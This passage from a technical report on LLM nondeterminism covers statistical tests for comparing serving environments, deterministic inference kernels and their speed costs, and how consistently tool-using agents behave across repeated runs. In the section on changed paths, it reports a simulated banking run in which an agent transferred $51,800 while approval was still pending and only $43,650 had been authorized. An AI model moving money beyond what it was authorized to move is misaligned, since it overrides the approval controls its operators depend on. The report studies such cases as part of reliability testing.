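where $b$ and $c$ are those two counts and $n$ is the number of questions. The margin of error falls to about 4.4 points without any extra requests.

When each prompt is run several times, the tester averages its runs within each environment and takes the difference between the averages. A permutation test can then randomly flip the signs of these differences and count how often their mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. This keeps all the runs of a prompt together. A conference poster, *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, reanalyzed a study from the medical journal JAMA and found that ignoring the correlation among repeated responses led to misleading claims of significance.

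Suzuki compared how many prompts varied on each route using an exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the p-value directly when counts are small. For Haiku 4.5's labels, four prompts varied only through Anthropic's interface and none only through Bedrock. If each of the four were equally likely to vary on either route, all four would vary on the same route with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, which is the p-value. A significant result at the 0.05 level would require at least six such prompts. For the full outputs, the p-value was below one in a million.

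Running many tests raises the risk of a false alarm. Comparing labels, cited passages and full outputs for seven models takes 21 tests, and about one of them would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 21 gives a stricter limit of 0.0024. Haiku 4.5's result for full outputs is well below that limit, but its result for cited passages (p = 0.006) is not. The 70 prompts also overlap because they came from only 49 pairs of device and requirement, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the p-values reflect.

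These tests show only that one route was steadier than the other. To show that the routes gave different answers, the tester has to compare outputs across routes, for example with a permutation test on the excess disagreement.

### Showing that two environments are equivalent

In the example with 200 questions, the p-value is 0.50, but the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the result does not show that the environments perform equally well. A test with too few prompts will usually find no significant difference even when the environments differ.

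An equivalence test requires the tester to choose the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, before seeing the data. The environments count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

Suppose the margin is 4 points either way, and the proportions stay the same when the tester uses ten times as many questions:

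| Questions | A's lead | 90% interval | McNemar's test | Equivalent within 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 points | −1.7 to 5.7 | p = 0.50 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | p = 0.005 | Yes |

The difference is statistically significant and small enough to accept with 2,000 questions, but 200 questions are too few to establish either a difference or equivalence.

The tester also has to decide what should be equivalent. If changed answers matter as well as accuracy, the tester can set a margin for the excess disagreement, such as 1 percentage point, and require the upper confidence limit to fall below it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes a way to choose what to compare. Before running a model, users list the properties that later steps depend on, and they treat two results as equivalent if those properties match.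 For a program, these might include its behavior in tests and any new software it requires, but not the wording of its comments.

Meeting a margin chosen after the results are known is weak evidence of consistency, because someone who has seen a 3-point difference can choose a 4-point margin.

### Recording a stack that the provider hides

Many published results leave out the details needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results on the benchmark MMLU-Pro from eight organizations, and 98% lacked at least one item in a minimal set of reproducibility details.

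Several reporting standards try to fix this. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate project despite its name, covers broad information such as the languages and types of input that a test used. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, concentrate on rerunning an evaluation. Their form has ten fields:

- system type
- base model and decoding settings
- generation prompts
- evaluation prompts
- judge configuration
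- retrieval setup
- tools and APIs
- intermediate records
- scoring procedure
- randomness controls, including the number of runs

Pattnayak and Bhatia checked 55 papers on systems that combine a model with other steps, such as document search. Three-quarters gave no seeds, sampling strategy or number of runs. They also tried to reconstruct the setups of 20 papers from the text alone and reported success with two. That count may be too high, because success required complete information about the model, prompts and decoding settings, and their table lists no paper with complete information on any of these.

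ReproEvalCard has no separate field for the provider, inference engine, GPU or date, so two teams could fill in identical cards for the same open model on different hosts and get scores several points apart. Pattnayak and Bhatia acknowledge that the form cannot guarantee reproducibility without access to proprietary models or infrastructure.

Customers can't report an engine version that the provider keeps secret, but they can record evidence of changes. Suzuki saved the headers, timestamps and token counts of every response. Li and colleagues recommend recording the measurement period, the completion and retry status, and several measures of speed. Higton and colleagues advise publishing the raw responses with the fullest available metadata. Together, these suggest the following record for each request:

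| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Requested and returned model names, endpoint, region and service tier | A redirect to another model or group of servers |
| Provider name returned by a router | A fallback to a different company |
| Exact request and any rejected settings | A setting that a library or provider changed |
| Time and position in the test | Drift or effects of load |
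| System fingerprint, if there is one | Some changes to the servers |
| Prompt, reasoning, output and cached token counts | Hidden prompt text, caching or a different amount of reasoning |
| Reason the output ended, errors and retries | Cut-off answers or missing data |
| Delay before the first token and generation speed | A possible change in hardware or load |
| Raw output | Errors in the parser or judge |

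Such records also let a tester rule out explanations afterwards. Suzuki used the cached token counts to check whether reusing earlier calculations explained the variation. Two runs through OpenAI's routes were equally likely to differ whether or not the provider had used its cache. Cache use was linked to differences between runs only through Google's Gemini API.

Failures need the same treatment in every environment. Suzuki retried 78 requests that failed when an account ran out of credit and 12 that exceeded a rate limit. Suzuki did not retry the 39 responses that reached the output limit without a usable answer, and counted them as different in every field. Retrying them would have made the OpenAI models that produced them look more repeatable.

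## What a perfect score shows under deterministic serving

Suzuki's Gemma server gave the same output every time because its inference engine ran in a deterministic mode, which stops other requests from affecting the arithmetic. In this mode, the software is built to produce 100% repeatability with greedy decoding. A perfect score confirms that the mode worked under the conditions tested, but it is weak evidence of the model's confidence in its answers and no evidence that they are right.

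### Fixing the order of additions

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines had to achieve this for three operations.

For RMSNorm, the simplest method is to give each token's list to a single core even when the batch is small. Some cores then sit idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, engineers can compile one version of the kernel, with one set of chip instructions, and use it for every batch. Thinking Machines' version was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, and the slowdown was greater at very small batch sizes.

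Attention is harder because the result for a token must not depend on how the engine divides the request's own text either. An engine might process 128 tokens at once, or process 48 new tokens after storing 80 earlier ones. If the kernel works in blocks of 32 and handles stored and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48, instead of four for all 128, so the order of additions changes. Putting the new tokens into the store first fixes this, because the kernel then always works through one continuous sequence.

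An attention kernel often has to split the earlier tokens among several cores to use the whole GPU while generating text. The usual method chooses the number of splits to suit the load and makes them equal, so 1,000 tokens might become four splits of 250. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each split instead. With a size of 256, the same tokens become three splits of 256 and one of 232, and the boundaries stay at 256, 512 and 768 as the text grows. Fixing the number of splits would not be enough, because four equal splits of 1,004 tokens would move the first boundary from 250 to 251.

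### The cost in speed

In Thinking Machines' 2025 demonstration, a server with one GPU generated 1,000 short completions from Qwen3-8B. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a deterministic mode that users have to turn on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes its mode as a beta feature. Estimates of the performance overhead vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported on the first version of SGLang's mode in September 2025. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both engines with larger models on four GPUs, and *BlockLock* (2026) tested vLLM with two smaller models.

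| Test | Engine and model | Time relative to the standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki | vLLM, Gemma 4 31B | 1.18 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B | 1.34 times on average |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and 14B | More than 2 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, the same two models | 2.83 to 10.3 times |

The tests measured different things, such as the total time for a job or the delay per output token. Load also affects the results a great deal. Xin and colleagues note that their largest gaps come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could finish them, so the queue kept growing.

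Several newer methods have less overhead. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but outputs can still vary because the engine chooses among them according to the batch. Detent, Xin and colleagues' own system, fixes those choices in advance to suit the expected traffic, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard mode. It can be slower if the traffic changes. In the worst case tested, one kind of traffic took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for another kind as with settings tuned for it. *BlockLock* keeps the shape of every batch constant, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%. *CoRun* (2026) also controls batch shapes, by padding, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

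*LLM-42* (2026) applies determinism only to the requests that need it. The engine generates their text at full speed, checks the tokens using a fixed order of additions, and redoes any that don't match. *LLM-42* reports that when ordinary batch-invariant kernels were used instead, one request needing determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

Customers of the main commercial APIs can't turn on deterministic serving. In Suzuki's tests, all seven commercial models gave varying outputs on at least one prompt through both of their routes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, states that hosted endpoints currently don't guarantee determinism.

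At least one hosted service is an exception. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which runs each request on a fixed type of GPU with fixed driver versions. EigenCloud's announcement, *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, reports identical results across 10,000 test runs and a slowdown of less than 2%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also uses batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). However, using these kernels does not amount to promising API customers identical output.

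### Perfect repeatability on two machines that disagree

Batch-invariant kernels do not remove differences between types of GPU. Suzuki measured these differences with a pipeline that judged 776 pairs, each consisting of a medical device and a requirement. Moving the pipeline from an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 to an H100 changed some of the passages it retrieved, but 650 prompts stayed exactly the same, and the labels for 30 of those changed. A second H100, tested eleven days later, matched the first exactly. Both types of GPU had perfect repeatability, but they disagreed on 4.6% of the identical prompts, and all of this was excess disagreement.

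An engine setting can similarly let load affect the output, even with the deterministic mode on. Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens that vLLM could process in one step from 16,600 to 4,096. When the pipeline judged one item at a time, every output still matched the original. With eight items at once, 122 outputs changed in one run and 114 in another, and the two runs differed from each other on 143. The new limit was too small for all the prompts at once, so how the engine divided each prompt depended on the others.

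In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found further gaps by comparing every logit bit for bit. They varied the batch, how they split the prompt and whether they reused stored text. They also compared generating tokens one at a time with processing them together. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, both engines' deterministic modes failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM with one attention kernel matched on only 193 of 296 batch comparisons. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so users of an unlisted model should run their own check.

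Sending the same prompt repeatedly to an idle server is a poor test of a deterministic mode because ordinary kernels may also pass. Xin and colleagues instead batched a request with different requests, changed its position in the batch and varied how much of its prompt was already cached. They compared the exact log-probabilities of the first 16 tokens, which can reveal a numerical change even when the text is identical. Standard SGLang still passed 17 of the 26 tests on Llama 3.1 70B without a deterministic mode.

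### An undecided model with a perfect score

Suppose a model gives a probability of 51% to answer A and 49% to answer B. With greedy decoding, a deterministic server returns A every time. Unanimity is 100% and semantic entropy is 0, as they would be if the model gave A a probability of 99.9%.

The two logits differ by only ln(51/49) ≈ 0.04, about a third of the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A new GPU or engine version could easily reverse their order. The server would then return B every time and again get a perfect score.

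When a model reasons before answering, greedy decoding can return a different answer from the one the model would give most often under sampling. Suppose the model starts its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first always leads to answer X, and the other two always lead to answer Y. Greedy decoding returns X every time, although sampling at temperature 1 would return Y 60% of the time.

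Deterministic serving also works without greedy decoding. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that a user can set a temperature above 0 and give each request its own seed. With 100 different seeds, the undecided model would return A about 51 times, and reusing those seeds would reproduce all 100 outputs.

SGLang's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 if a request doesn't set one. A tester who sends a prompt 100 times at temperature 1 without setting seeds should therefore get 100 identical outputs, and may wrongly conclude that the model is certain. However, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top_p.

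### Miller's argument against lowering the temperature

Some evaluators set the temperature to 0 to stop benchmark scores from varying. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because lowering the temperature can remove the variance between runs of the same question but increase the variance between questions.

In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance between runs is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. The variance between runs falls to zero, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

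Since 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, one greedy run is exactly as uncertain as one sampled run. The difference is that more runs help only when the model samples. These are the standard errors for a test of 100 questions:

| Runs per question | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Unlimited | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |

In a second example, the chances of a right answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. The average score is 66.7% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, because the right answer is the more likely one on three-quarters of the questions. The variance between questions rises from 1/27 at temperature 1 to 3/16 at temperature 0. The total variance for a single run is slightly lower at temperature 0 (0.19 against 0.22), but that run overstates the model's accuracy at temperature 1 by 8 points. Didenko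 and colleagues repeat Miller's warning but merge the two examples, although the average score changes only in the second.

Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, if the endpoint returns that probability and the test involves no reasoning. This removes the variance between runs without changing the temperature. Otherwise, the evaluator should average several sampled runs per question.

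The argument applies only when the questions are a sample from a larger set and the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on the rest, so it does not cover a team that cares only about its own 100 questions. Miller also makes an exception for studying the model at the new temperature, so a company whose product runs at temperature 0 should test it at temperature 0.

### Exact repetition or a sample of answers

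Exact repetition makes debugging much easier. If an engineer changes one line of a prompt, keeps everything else fixed, and gets a different output, the new line must be the cause. On an ordinary server, the engineer might need dozens of runs to rule out chance.

Auditors have a similar need. Suzuki argues that regenerating an old assessment shows that the recorded system still produces it, which a stored copy cannot show. But manufacturers must keep technical documents for medical devices for at least ten years, and the original type of GPU may be unavailable by then, so they also need stored copies.

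Exact repetition also helps when the auditor does not trust the operator. In Alves and colleagues' system, independent verifiers rerun a disputed request and compare the bytes, and an operator whose output doesn't match loses money it has deposited. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) warns that accepting approximate matches would let a dishonest operator hide messages in the output or run unreported computations.

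In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and learns from those that earn high rewards. The training software recalculates the probability of each token, and if its arithmetic differs from the inference engine's, the model is trained on slightly wrong probabilities. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps when the arithmetic differed. With identical arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse, which could be prevented either by making the arithmetic identical or by applying a statistical correction for the mismatch.

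Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object in *Stochastic CHAOS* to making determinism the default goal. They argue that a language model defines a probability for every possible output, and that a test that looks at only one output per prompt will miss rare failures. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time at a product's normal temperature, a greedy test may never show it, while 300 sampled runs probably would. They would rather keep the mix of outputs stable across seeds and hardware, and the meaning stable when the wording varies. They accept that bit-for-bit determinism is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

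Their objection is a good reason not to judge a model by a single greedy output, but it applies much less to batch-invariant kernels, which also work with sampling. Reinforcement learning needs both sampling and deterministic computation, because the model has to try varied responses and the trainer has to compute the same probabilities for them. Reproducing a past decision or tracing a software fault requires exact repetition, while estimating a model's uncertainty or its rate of rare failures requires many samples. An evaluator can do both on a deterministic server by using a different seed for each run and recording it.

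### Repeating a wrong answer

Repeatability doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose that in all 1,000 runs, a model says that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Its repeatability is 100%, with a Wilson lower limit of 99.6%, but its accuracy is 0%. A second model that says 91 is prime 60% of the time and not prime 40% of the time has a pairwise match rate of only 52%, but its accuracy is 40%.

The same thing happened on a real benchmark when Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K under three levels of load. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed, so the model got the same 84 of the 1,319 problems wrong at every load, for an accuracy of 93.63%. Some of those may be errors in the answer key, but on a corrected set of 1,209 problems, the model still got between 39 and 47 wrong across the engine modes tested. In the standard mode, the answers to 33 of the original problems changed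 with the load, but accuracy was about the same as in the deterministic mode, between 93.7% and 94.0%.

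## Repeatability of tool-using agents

Deterministic serving returns the same output only for the same input. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and those tools supply part of its input. If a search returns something new, the agent's later text can change even when serving is deterministic. An agent also takes actions, so a tester has to compare its actions as well as its answers.

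### Levels of comparison

Suppose an agent investigates the same bank transfer twice. Arguments are the inputs it gives a tool.

| Level | Run 1 | Run 2 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Escalate | Escalate | Yes |
| Set of tools | Customer profile, sanctions check | Customer profile, sanctions check | Yes |
| Order of calls | Profile, then sanctions | Profile, then sanctions | Yes |
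| Calls with arguments | Sanctions check on "Acme Ltd" | Sanctions check on "Acme Holdings" | No |
| Calls with arguments and results | No match found | One match found | No |

The last four levels form a ranking, as Khatchadourian explains in *Replayable Financial Agents*. The order of the calls can be worked out from the full list, and the set of tools from the order. Two runs that agree at a finer level therefore agree at every coarser one, but runs that agree at a coarser level may still differ at a finer one. With exact matching on the same runs, the agreement rate cannot rise as the comparison gets finer.

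This ranking does not include the final decision. Two runs can call the same tools in the same order and decide differently, or reach the same decision with different tools, so a tester has to measure both the tool calls and the decision.

### Live reruns and frozen replays

In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again. A change in its output can come from the model or from the data, since a customer's balance, for example, may have changed between runs. In a frozen replay, the tester supplies the same tool responses each time, so the data cannot cause a difference.

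A frozen replay needs more than a list of recorded responses, because the agent may make a tool call that it did not make in the first run. If it looks up customer B and receives the recorded answer about customer A, the replay is invalid. The tester can stop the run and count it as different, or build simulated tools that can answer any valid call. Tools that change data also need a reset between runs. Otherwise, the second run may start with a refund already issued during the first.

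Some replays reuse the model's recorded outputs as well. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every model call, tool call and routing decision. A full replay takes all of these from the record, so it repeats exactly, but this is no evidence that the model would do the same again. Full replay is useful for testing the code around the model.

A "cut-point replay" runs selected steps of a recorded run live and takes the rest from the record. In one example, an agent was asked for a trade of about $1,000 but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay supplies the model's recorded instruction to sell but runs the trading tool live, so an engineer can check whether a new limit blocks the sale. If every step came from the record, the bad sale would appear whether or not the limit worked. Cut-point tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents that Chawla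 and Koul tried, though they wrote the incidents and the tests together and used simulated models. The replay stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it does not detect a change of order that leaves those counts the same.

### Same decision, different path

Khatchadourian, who also co-wrote the cross-provider study of banking tasks, developed the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH) to run financial agents repeatedly and compare their records. *Replayable Financial Agents* applies it to two sets of 50 invented cases with simulated tools. In one set, the agent decides whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a compliance alert, and in the other, whether to repair, escalate or quarantine a faulty data record. The table gives some of the unanimity rates.

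| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data records | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the data records, Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases but its sequence of tools on only 26%. For example, all three runs chose to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but only one also called the tool that alerts a human. GPT-OSS 20B did the opposite on three compliance cases, calling the same tools in the same order every time but changing its decision.

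*DFAH-Bench*, the later benchmark, reports modal shares for Sonnet 4 on the data records of 94.7% for decisions and 67.3% for sequences. Combined with the unanimity rates, these figures show that all three runs followed the same sequence on 13 of the 50 cases, two of the three matched on 25, and all three differed on 12.

In July 2026, Khatchadourian collected new runs for *DFAH-Bench*, with two newer models and three runs of each of the 100 cases. This time the records included arguments and results. The figures are modal shares, with a minimum of 33.3%:

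| Model | Decision | Tool names in order | Names, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

Even when all three runs reached the same decision, the full path varied in about two-thirds of cases for both models. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because there are only three possible decisions but a huge number of possible paths. The requests also left out the sampling settings, so the variation includes ordinary sampling randomness. Ten runs lacked a valid record, and Khatchadourian excluded all three runs of each affected case.

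One of Sonnet 5's cases shows a difference that the finer comparison catches. The data record apparently lacked a CUSIP, a code that identifies a security. In all three runs, the agent called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. But when it searched for earlier fixes in the first run, it used the search string "value missing cusip ticker corporate_actions" and found nothing. In the other two runs, it used "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. Missing this history did no visible harm, because the history supported the decision the agent made anyway. If the earlier cases had ended in a simple repair, the agent would have missed that information in the first run.

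The same case shows how exact matching can overstate variation. The agent worded its reason for escalating differently each time, so the case scores 33.3% instead of the 66.7% it would probably get without that text. Across all cases, Sonnet 5's agreement is 56.9% when only the returned results are compared, against 45.0% for full paths, so it sometimes sent different arguments across runs and got the same information back.

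### Faults in the record

The 84% figure for Sonnet 4 may overstate how often the model repeated its decision. When the parser found no valid decision in an output, it filled in the last label on the task's list, and the logs did not mark the substitution. For the data records, that label was "quarantine", which according to *DFAH-Bench* was Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 cases. Some of those decisions may have come from the parser. Even if none did, a model that gives nearly every case the same label will easily repeat its decisions, whatever path it takes. For the July 2026 runs, the parser treated a missing decision as invalid instead.

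The logs also recorded the wrong temperature for the Claude models. They listed it as 0, but the requests had not set a temperature, so the models ran at Anthropic's default. Ordinary sampling may explain much of Sonnet 4's variation, but someone reading only the logs would have ruled it out. In cases where decisions changed, the software also rewrote the logs with empty lists of tool outputs, which removed the evidence most needed to investigate those changes.

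Khatchadourian also tested how missing calls in the records affect measured agreement. Two small local models each ran eight arithmetic cases three times, for 48 runs in total, and each model repeated its decisions and full paths perfectly. Khatchadourian then deleted the first call from every record and, in a separate version, all the calls. Agreement stayed at 100% in both versions because records missing the same calls still match one another.

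A check for required tools caught 24 of the 48 damaged records, because the other 24 came from cases that did not require any tool. Comparing each record with a second log, written as each tool finished, caught all 48. Both logs came from the same program, so the comparison would have missed a fault that affected both.

An empty record of tool calls is not always a fault, but it can produce a perfect consistency score. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Granite 3.3 scored 100% for both the set and the order of its tools because it never called any. Testers should therefore report how often an agent used tools as well as how consistently it used them.

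### Evidence from other authors

Khatchadourian's two studies share invented cases and some records, so they do not independently confirm each other. Three other groups have found similar patterns with different tasks.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same call, and the temperature was 1. Yagubyan compared the sequences of tool names by edit distance, counting tools instead of characters, and found an average similarity of 0.87. For arguments, the average overlap was 0.69. Yagubyan compared arguments between calls at the same position in each sequence, so one extra call near the start can make all the later calls look different. Some of the variation in arguments is therefore variation in order.

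*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models five times per task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The agents' mix of actions varied much less between runs than the order of those actions. Matching the order is a stricter test, since two runs with the same order must also have the same mix. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task.

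*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most serious differences. It tested two small open models on 50 simulated clinical tasks, running each model five times on each task. The models could order tests, medication or referrals. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders varied between runs on all 43. On 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. On 28 of the 43, the orders differed in a medical code, a recorded value or a dose.

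The benchmark's own score did not capture much of this variation, because all five runs failed on 22 of the 43 tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues also report that two runs of Llama placed different orders 78% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3 4B. They warn that these rates may not apply to stronger models. The study shows that agents fail in different ways, but whenever an agent passed a task in every run, its orders had no real differences.

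### When a changed path matters

Reading two unrelated records in a different order is harmless because the agent ends up with the same information. Order matters when one step authorizes another. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) describes a simulated banking task in which Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 while its approval request was pending and only $43,650 was authorized. In another run, it waited for approval and then transferred the same amount. The final balances could be identical even though only the second transfer was authorized.

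Different actions can also have the same effect. In an early version of another Bank-World task, Gemini considered giving a customer a single $204 credit but instead gave two, of $121 and $83; either was acceptable. Repeating a search usually only takes extra time, but retrying a payment that has already gone through charges someone twice.

A small difference in the text of a tool call can have a large effect or none. In some clinical runs, the agent sent its order to the general address of the records server instead of the address for that type of order. The benchmark reported success either way because it never carried out the orders. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to both addresses on a real copy of the server, the server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. In other runs, the agent's label for the same procedure code varied between "Orthopaedic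 surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral", which did not change the order.

A change in an agent's search matters if it leads the agent to different evidence. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3 32B on a programming task at temperature 0. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched the single file put its code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded. The narrower search may not have caused the failure, since that run did find the right file.

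Across many tasks, agents tend to fail more often when their sequence of tool calls varies between runs. In Yagubyan's study, agents were right 90.2% of the time where their tool sequences were most consistent and 61.2% where they were least consistent. Variation in the arguments passed to tools had no clear link to success. These results are partly due to the scoring, which fails any run that omits a required tool but checks only a few key arguments.

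*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar link on 200 questions that required searching several documents. Four models each answered every question ten times. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions cause both varied sequences and wrong answers. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Varied sequences are therefore a reason to check an answer, but consistent ones are only weak evidence that it is right. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent was consistent and wrong.

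It makes sense to compare each kind of step by its effect. For a search, the tester can compare the returned results. For a payment or an order, the tester can compare the final state of the database and check separately that any required approval came first. For free text written for a person, such as a reason for escalating, the tester needs to compare the meaning.

### Agreement and repeated success

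In one Bank-World task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini made the same wrong payments in all eight runs, giving one partner $165 too much.

A measure called pass^k, which comes from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, counts only success. It is the chance that an agent completes a task in all of $k$ runs. If it succeeded in $c$ of $n$ recorded runs, the estimate is

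$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Pass^8 is 0, while pass@2 is 96%. The chance that two runs have the same outcome is 57%, slightly higher than pass^2, because it also counts pairs of failures.

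Testers calculate pass^k for each task and average it over the tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 50%. One that solves each task half the time has the same average success rate but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

The table shows how far these measures can diverge. The Qwen figures come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 507 business tasks such as changing a booking. The Bank-World figures cover the 25 Bank-World tasks without a simulated colleague.

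| Agent and test | $k$ | Average success | At least one of $k$ | All $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview, programming | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Bank-World | 8 | 38.5% | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Bank-World | 8 | 42.0% | 68% | 24% |

Gemini and Opus had similar average success on Bank-World, but Opus completed six of the 25 tasks every time and Gemini none. They were nearly even on the 25 tasks with a simulated colleague, where Opus completed two every time and Gemini one. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the programming agent DeepSWE-preview. If it had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, the probability of five successes in a row would be only 0.5%. The actual figure is 15.5% because the agent solves some tasks almost every time.

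Pass^k does not require the runs to follow the same path. On the business tasks, a run succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state, makes no unwanted changes and, for some tasks, gives an acceptable final answer. An agent could therefore take a different path in each of 20 runs and still have a pass^20 of 100%.

The formula assumes that the runs are exchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this assumption is valid only when earlier runs leave external state unchanged for later ones. Li, Ko and colleagues therefore restore the database before every run.
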